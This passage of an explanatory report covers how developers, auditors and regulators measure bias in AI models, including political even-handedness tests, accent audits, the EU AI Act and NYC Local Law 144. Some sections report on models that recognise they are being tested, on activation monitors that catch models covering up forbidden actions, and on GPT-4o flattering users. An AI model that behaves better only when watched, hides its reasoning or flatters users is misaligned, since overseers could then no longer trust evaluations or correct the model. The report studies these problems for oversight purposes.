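Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025, at first by hand. Its automated test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks that include persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers in a pair are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

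If these scores are the shares of pairs that passed, then by the sample-size formula 1,350 pairs should be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points between two models. Anthropic treats the top four models as similar. Neighbouring scores among them are only a point apart, which could easily be chance, but the 3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably real, though small. GPT-5's score is also too far below the others to be chance, but the set-up may explain some of the gap. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt, to which it had recently added instructions to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

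The score also doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that fails 5% of pairs might give the worse response to each side equally often or always to the same side, and only the latter would be a political slant in the usual sense.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. The six models being graded had an average pass rate of 89.5%, and two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree about 81% of the time. By this estimate, the two model graders got a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the human graders got about a fifth of the way. People may not share a clear idea of even-handedness. If so, the two model graders may agree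 because they learned the same convention.

Both companies' tests focus on American politics, and Anthropic's covers only single exchanges. OpenAI's early results suggested that the same kinds of fault occur in other regions. But an English-only test can't detect political answers that change between languages, as Claude Opus 4.8's did.

### An outside audit of accents

Outsiders can run paired tests on commercial models without seeing the training data or the weights. In November 2026, University of Washington researchers reported such an audit of models from Google and OpenAI. According to Schlosser's *Accent bias* (2026), the models scored speakers in interviews and tests, and gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers even when everyone read the same script.

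Since the words were identical, the gap must come from how the recordings sounded. Accent may not be the only cause, because speakers also differ in pace, pitch and microphone. Auditors usually address this by recording many people with each accent, and the number of speakers then matters more than the number of recordings. If an audit has 3,600 recordings per accent from only ten people, and scores for the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, those recordings give about as much information as 190 independent ones.

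What the model is supposed to score also matters. A test of spoken English may reasonably include pronunciation, although a Nigerian accent is not an error. In a job interview, a lower score for the same answer in a different accent is much harder to justify.

In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues pair the same recording of a native speaker with different faces, in English and in Korean, and ask models to judge the speech. Because the recording is the same, any difference in the scores must come from the face. This is a visual version of the matched-guise test. They found that the effect of the faces differed between the two languages.

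Other work suggests that accent bias is a stable property of a model but depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* tests models on human recordings from two collections with different speakers, first languages and scripts. Models ranked similarly by accent bias in both, with a correlation of 0.76. In both collections, models showed the most bias when giving advice and the least when reviewing a job candidate. The average bias scores for these tasks in the second collection, which has only 24 speakers, were 8.25 and 1.97. An audit that covers only job candidate reviews could therefore underestimate how much accent affects a model's other answers.

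*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine speech models relatively robust to the speaker's demographic group, but very sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options. This may look more favourable than the University of Washington result because the questions were multiple-choice with a right answer, which leaves less room for a speaker's voice to matter than an open-ended judgement of an interview.

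An outside audit like this can show that a product treats speakers differently, but not why. The cause could be too few Nigerian recordings in the speech data, a stereotype from written text, or a preference that raters passed on. Google and OpenAI would have to investigate the cause themselves.

### Monitors that read internal activity

All of these methods judge a model by its output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic is putting more work into monitors that inspect a model's activations because it worries that more of a model's reasoning will take place without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

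One way to read activations is to translate them into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activations. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

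A monitor like this could show that a model had identified a job applicant as a woman before rating her. To find out whether this affected the rating, someone would still have to change the applicant's gender and compare the ratings. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so some may be wrong. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Those monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as covering up a forbidden action, not social bias.

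Monitoring activations may also be least effective for the stereotypes that are hardest to see. A monitor that searched activations for signs of race would probably have missed the covert associations reported in *Aligned but Blind*, because the model often made them without representing race.

### Unknown users and privacy

To check whether real users get unequal treatment, a developer needs to know something about them. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to learn whether users were children, doctors or people in elder care, without collecting anything that identifies them. These aims conflict because even a log without names can identify someone through its timestamps and details. Anthropic describes a trade-off between privacy and detail in Clio, its tool for summarizing how people use Claude.

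Developers could infer a user's group from the conversation, but mislabeling users makes real gaps between groups harder to detect. If 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups belong in the other, a true 2-point gap appears as 1.2 points. At a 10% base rate, detecting the gap then takes 10,000 cases per group instead of 3,600. The guesses may also rely on stereotypes, such as assuming that a user who asks about nursing is a woman.

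*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, proposes dividing the monitoring between the companies that provide general-purpose models and the businesses that build products on them. A provider can't foresee all the uses of its model, and a gap between groups that is harmless in one setting may be unfair in another. The businesses are closer to the users, so the paper recommends that they test their own products and share information about users and personalization, while providers disclose whom they supply. Raman and colleagues prefer this to a fixed numerical rule, such as requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the others'. But a small business may have too few users to detect anything except a large gap, so the arrangement depends on businesses pooling their results. The NIST workshops suggest this will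 be difficult, because companies have little incentive to share such information and may have promised their customers not to.

### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Developers and auditors often test a model in a slightly different setup from the one people use. OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search from its test for political bias, because separate systems choose the sources. A model could summarize its sources fairly and still give a slanted answer if the search returned mostly one side. Memory and personalization can also change answers, and a test that starts every conversation from scratch would miss those changes.

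Models may also detect that they are being tested. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If it behaves better in such cases, the test results will be too favourable. Overly favourable results are particularly likely with paired prompts about race or gender, since models already show fewer stereotypes when a task is obviously about bias. A developer could make the test less obvious by rerunning real conversations, with permission, and changing only a name or a phrase in dialect.

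### Biases nobody measures

Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easiest to find. Gender is easy to vary in a prompt, and American party politics is easy to turn into paired prompts, so both get a lot of attention. A model could, for example, give worse advice to people who write in short sentences and still pass every published test.

Another concern in the workshops was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Anthropic uses even-handedness both to train Claude and to evaluate it, so training could teach the model to write two essays of equal length and polish without removing a slant in its choice of facts. An outside test with different criteria helps because the developer hasn't trained the model to pass it.

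Users can notice problems that no test covers, as they did with the flattery in GPT-4o. *Intellectual freedom by design* describes OpenAI's feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. But feedback is skewed too. Rao and colleagues report that most people ignore automated surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Users also can't report bias they can't see. A job applicant who gets a slightly lower score because of an accent never learns what score the same answer would have received in another voice.

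## Whether hard-to-trace biases justify ongoing monitoring

Monitoring takes staff and computing, raises privacy problems and misses many biases. A common argument for doing it anyway starts from the biases that nobody can trace:

1. Nobody can predict some biases from the training data.
2. Developers can't reliably remove a bias at its source if they can't trace it.
3. The harm a bias does depends on how people use the model.
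4. Someone therefore has to keep measuring models in use.

The conclusion holds up, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with tracing.

### Testing each step

Developers can predict some biases, but they can't know in advance which ones they have missed. Bhalla and colleagues predicted most of what a preference dataset would change, and word counts in the pretraining text give some idea of which stereotypes a model will favour. But no pair in Olmo 3's preference data resembled the sycophancy that the data produced, and the researchers Ye and colleagues tested usually missed a dataset's intended side effect. Developers therefore have to look at how the trained model behaves.

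The claim about removal is harder to defend. The hard part of tracing is usually finding individual examples, and a fix rarely requires that. Blank and colleagues never found the pairs responsible for Olmo 3's sycophancy, yet it almost disappeared when they reversed the labels. OpenAI got rid of GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, without establishing which change had caused it. Developers can also train against a bias without knowing its source because, under the reward formula, a large enough reward gap in the opposite direction cancels it.

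Developers who fix a bias without knowing its source have no good reason to expect the fix to hold. The bias may survive in another language or return with the next round of training. They can find out only by measuring again, so an untraced bias is a reason to keep testing after a fix.

The claim that harm depends on use is the best supported of the three. Suppose a tool scores job applicants from two equally large groups. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If an employer interviews the top half of applicants, that includes about 54% of one group and 46% of the other, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, that includes about 6.1% and 4.0%, a ratio of 0.66. The model is the same in both cases, and its developer may not know which cut-off an employer has chosen. According to the ninth recital of the European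 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, harmful biases can also result from the actions of deployers, the organizations that put a system to use.

The difficulty of tracing a bias doesn't by itself mean that anyone has to monitor a model after release. Tests before release would be enough if they covered every important use, and monitoring would be pointless if it couldn't detect the bias. Tests clearly don't cover every use of general-purpose chatbots. Monitoring can detect some biases, but it may completely miss a slight lean in answers to rarely asked questions. The argument therefore supports monitoring for measurable biases in uses where the harm could justify the cost.

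### If every bias were traceable

Developers would need to monitor their models even if they could trace any biased answer to the training examples behind it, because tracing starts from a biased answer that someone has noticed. An influence function, for example, needs a query, and developers would not know which query to choose for a bias they didn't suspect.

The health-care algorithm is a good example. Its bias had a simple source that could be traced, but no one found it until researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

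Products also change. This is Metaxa and Engler's main reason for monitoring, and it applies equally to traceable biases. Even after a slant is removed from one version, a developer can still introduce another the following month by adding a system prompt.

Better tracing would make monitoring more valuable, since each bias detected could lead to a repair. Difficulty tracing a bias mainly affects what happens after it is detected. A developer who has removed a known source can stop testing after a few checks, while one who has suppressed a bias without finding its source has reason to keep testing for it in every later version.

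### Patches that leave the cause in place

Critics can object that monitoring without tracing encourages superficial fixes. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins left the habit in the weights, where users could bring it back. A similar patch for a social bias could be worse than no patch, because it could hide the bias. If a developer responds to complaints about racist remarks by filtering the remarks, the complaints will stop, but the model's ratings of job applicants may be as biased as before.

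This is a real danger, but developers can reduce it by continuing to test the model without the patch. If the bias is still there when they remove the filter or the added instruction, the cause remains and any product without the patch could show the bias. They should also test for forms of the bias that the patch didn't target, such as bias against a dialect when the patch concerns named groups.

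Patching a model before the cause of a bias is fully understood can be reasonable. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI could change its system prompt faster than it could restore the old model, and waiting for a full explanation would have left users with the flattering version for longer.

### "Untraceable" as an excuse

A company could also use the difficulty of tracing to avoid responsibility, by arguing that it can't be blamed for a bias if nobody knows the cause. Hendrix (2026) reports a related concern from Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who warns that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain. She also argues that weakening disparate-impact law makes the problem worse. Under that law, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without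 sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

Whether a company can excuse a bias by saying that it can't find the cause depends on what the law holds it liable for. The excuse doesn't help if the company is liable for unequal results, but it is close to a complete defence if someone has to prove that the company meant to discriminate. Illinois places a duty on the use of AI. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments, in effect since January 2026, that prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions.

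Some biases are also untraceable only because of a company's choices, such as discarding its rollouts or not recording which models wrote its training answers. It would be reasonable to expect companies to keep such records before accepting that a bias has no identifiable source.

### Finding harm only after it has happened

Monitoring real decisions finds a bias only after people have suffered from it, and the number of people can be estimated. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a gap of d takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² cases per group. Of those cases in the disadvantaged group, a share d are people whom the tool refused because of the bias. Multiplying the two gives the number harmed by the time a monitor can reliably detect the gap:

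16p(1 − p) / d

The table uses a base refusal rate of 10%.

| Gap in refusal rates | Cases needed per group | People refused because of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 576 | 29 |
| 2 points | 3,600 | 72 |
| Half a point | 57,600 | 288 |

Smaller biases harm more people before anyone can detect them, which is a strong reason not to rely on real decisions alone to find them. But if a tool with a 2-point gap would otherwise have judged a million people from the disadvantaged group, finding the gap after the first 3,600 would still spare almost 20,000 of them from harm.

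Paired prompts avoid much of the problem because the applicants are invented. A developer can run them before release and again after every update, when few people or none have used the new version. This kind of monitoring is pre-release testing continued after release, and it costs little once the prompts exist. Watching real conversations is expensive and intrusive, and it needs a separate justification, namely that real use contains biases the fixed prompts would miss.

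### What other remedies can replace

Yahia and colleagues recommend dealing with stereotypes during pretraining. This would benefit every product built on the base model, including those whose makers never test for bias. The Pythia experiment with swapped pronouns shows that a targeted edit can work but can overshoot, so a developer would still have to measure the outcome. Changing the web text also can't remove a bias that comes from the choice of teacher models in preference training.

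Screening post-training data costs much less than repeating pretraining, and it can stop a bias before it reaches users. A developer who finds that the preference data favors flattering answers can fix the data that day. But screening preference pairs misses some concepts and any values that the reward model inherited, and rollouts can't be screened in advance because the model generates them during training. Screening can replace some of the work of finding biases after release, but developers still need to measure what the finished model does.

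Testing before release is the closest substitute for monitoring because it measures behaviour directly, but how well it works depends on the product. If an employer uses an unchanging model to score applications for one kind of job, a thorough test on realistic applications could cover nearly every case the model will handle, at least until the applicants change. A general chatbot has too many uses to test so completely, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not catch its flattery of users.

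Disclosing data lets outsiders check a developer's explanation of a bias and sometimes find a better one. Blank and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 depended on such disclosure. For post-training biases, the most useful disclosures would be the reward signals, the labels and the names of the teacher models. A list of websites leaves these out. Outsiders would still have to notice a bias before they could trace it, and published data wouldn't show them how the model treats people in private conversations.

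A developer with a limited budget should probably start with pre-release tests and rerun them on every version. Tests don't depend on any theory of where a bias comes from, and developers need them to check whether other remedies worked. Changing data makes most sense when evidence already points to the source of a bias.

### The EU AI Act: duties on data and duties after sale

The AI Act regulates both the data and the behaviour of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

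The article depends on people being able to find a bias by examining data, which they often can. It covers labelling and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who followed it carefully would have had to ask whether medical spending represents medical need. But the same examination would probably have found nothing wrong with the preference pairs that made Olmo 3 sycophantic. A small company also probably could not examine the data behind a hiring tool that it built on another company's model.

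According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that the systems still comply with the Act's requirements, including those on data. This duty applies even if a provider has found no bias in the data used to develop the system. Providers can therefore discover problems in use that they missed when examining that data, even if they can't explain the cause.

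Neither duty applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. According to the regulation, the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

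Article 72 is in a chapter that the postponement doesn't mention. In practice it is delayed too, because the postponed rules determine which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems need it.

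A provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This exemption fits the view that monitoring matters because systems change, but it fits poorly with the argument from unpredictable biases, since an unchanged model can carry an undiscovered bias for years.

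One amendment should make monitoring easier. To compare groups, developers need data on characteristics such as race and health, which European privacy law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process this data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they can't pass it to anyone else. The ban on sharing will make it harder for small businesses to pool their records, although they could presumably still share overall results. The regulation doesn't require the newly included companies to look for bias.

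Articles 10 and 72 cover only high-risk systems, so a political slant in an ordinary chatbot would generally fall outside both.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City regulates hiring tools by their results. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

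For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The auditor doesn't need to know how the tool learned to make its choices. The law thus rests on the assumptions that measuring outcomes is useful even when the cause of a bias is unknown, and that publicity will put pressure on employers.

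For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the earlier example of two groups with slightly different averages, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top 5%, the ratio between the groups' interview rates would be 0.66, but the auditor would still report 0.85.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116 from the law's first 16 months. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. The other companies weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses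 it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Earlier researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Many of the audits also lacked information on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a large gap. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 women didn't state their sex and 5 of them advanced, the true rate for women is 47 in 140 and the ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool appeared to satisfy or violate the 0.8 rule.

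The researchers also noticed that employers and auditors tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the old one. They knew of no public archive kept by the city. Without the earlier results, outsiders cannot tell whether a tool is getting better or worse, which defeats much of the purpose of repeated measurement.

The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

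The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more staff, a larger budget and a new research division. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. This suggests that employers have more reason to comply than before, though it doesn't show that more of them are complying. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

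### US federal rules on "unbiased AI"

New American federal contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025), which carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

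Under the neutrality principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but the specific duty on developers is not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements that users haven't asked for or can't readily see. That duty suits a slant that a company chose much better than one that arose as a side effect of training, and a company that can't trace a lean could plausibly say that it never intended one.

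The memo requires agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as a model card, which often summarizes training and test results. Agencies can decide whether to also ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, how it tested for bias, and what it found. The memo is unusual in mentioning post-training, but it advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where possible.

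After purchase, the only compulsory monitoring is through complaints. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. Suppliers must also accept feedback, though a general inbox is enough. An employee could report a blatantly partisan answer this way, but would probably never notice a slight lean across thousands of answers. An agency could detect such a lean by running paired political prompts itself, but the memo mentions this method only as something suppliers might already use.

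There is little public evidence on compliance. A Department of Energy (2026) acquisition letter from May explains the principles and the duty to enforce them, so at least one department has passed the policy on to the people who buy software. The letter doesn't show whether any supplier has changed a model or lost a contract. The memo excludes national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.
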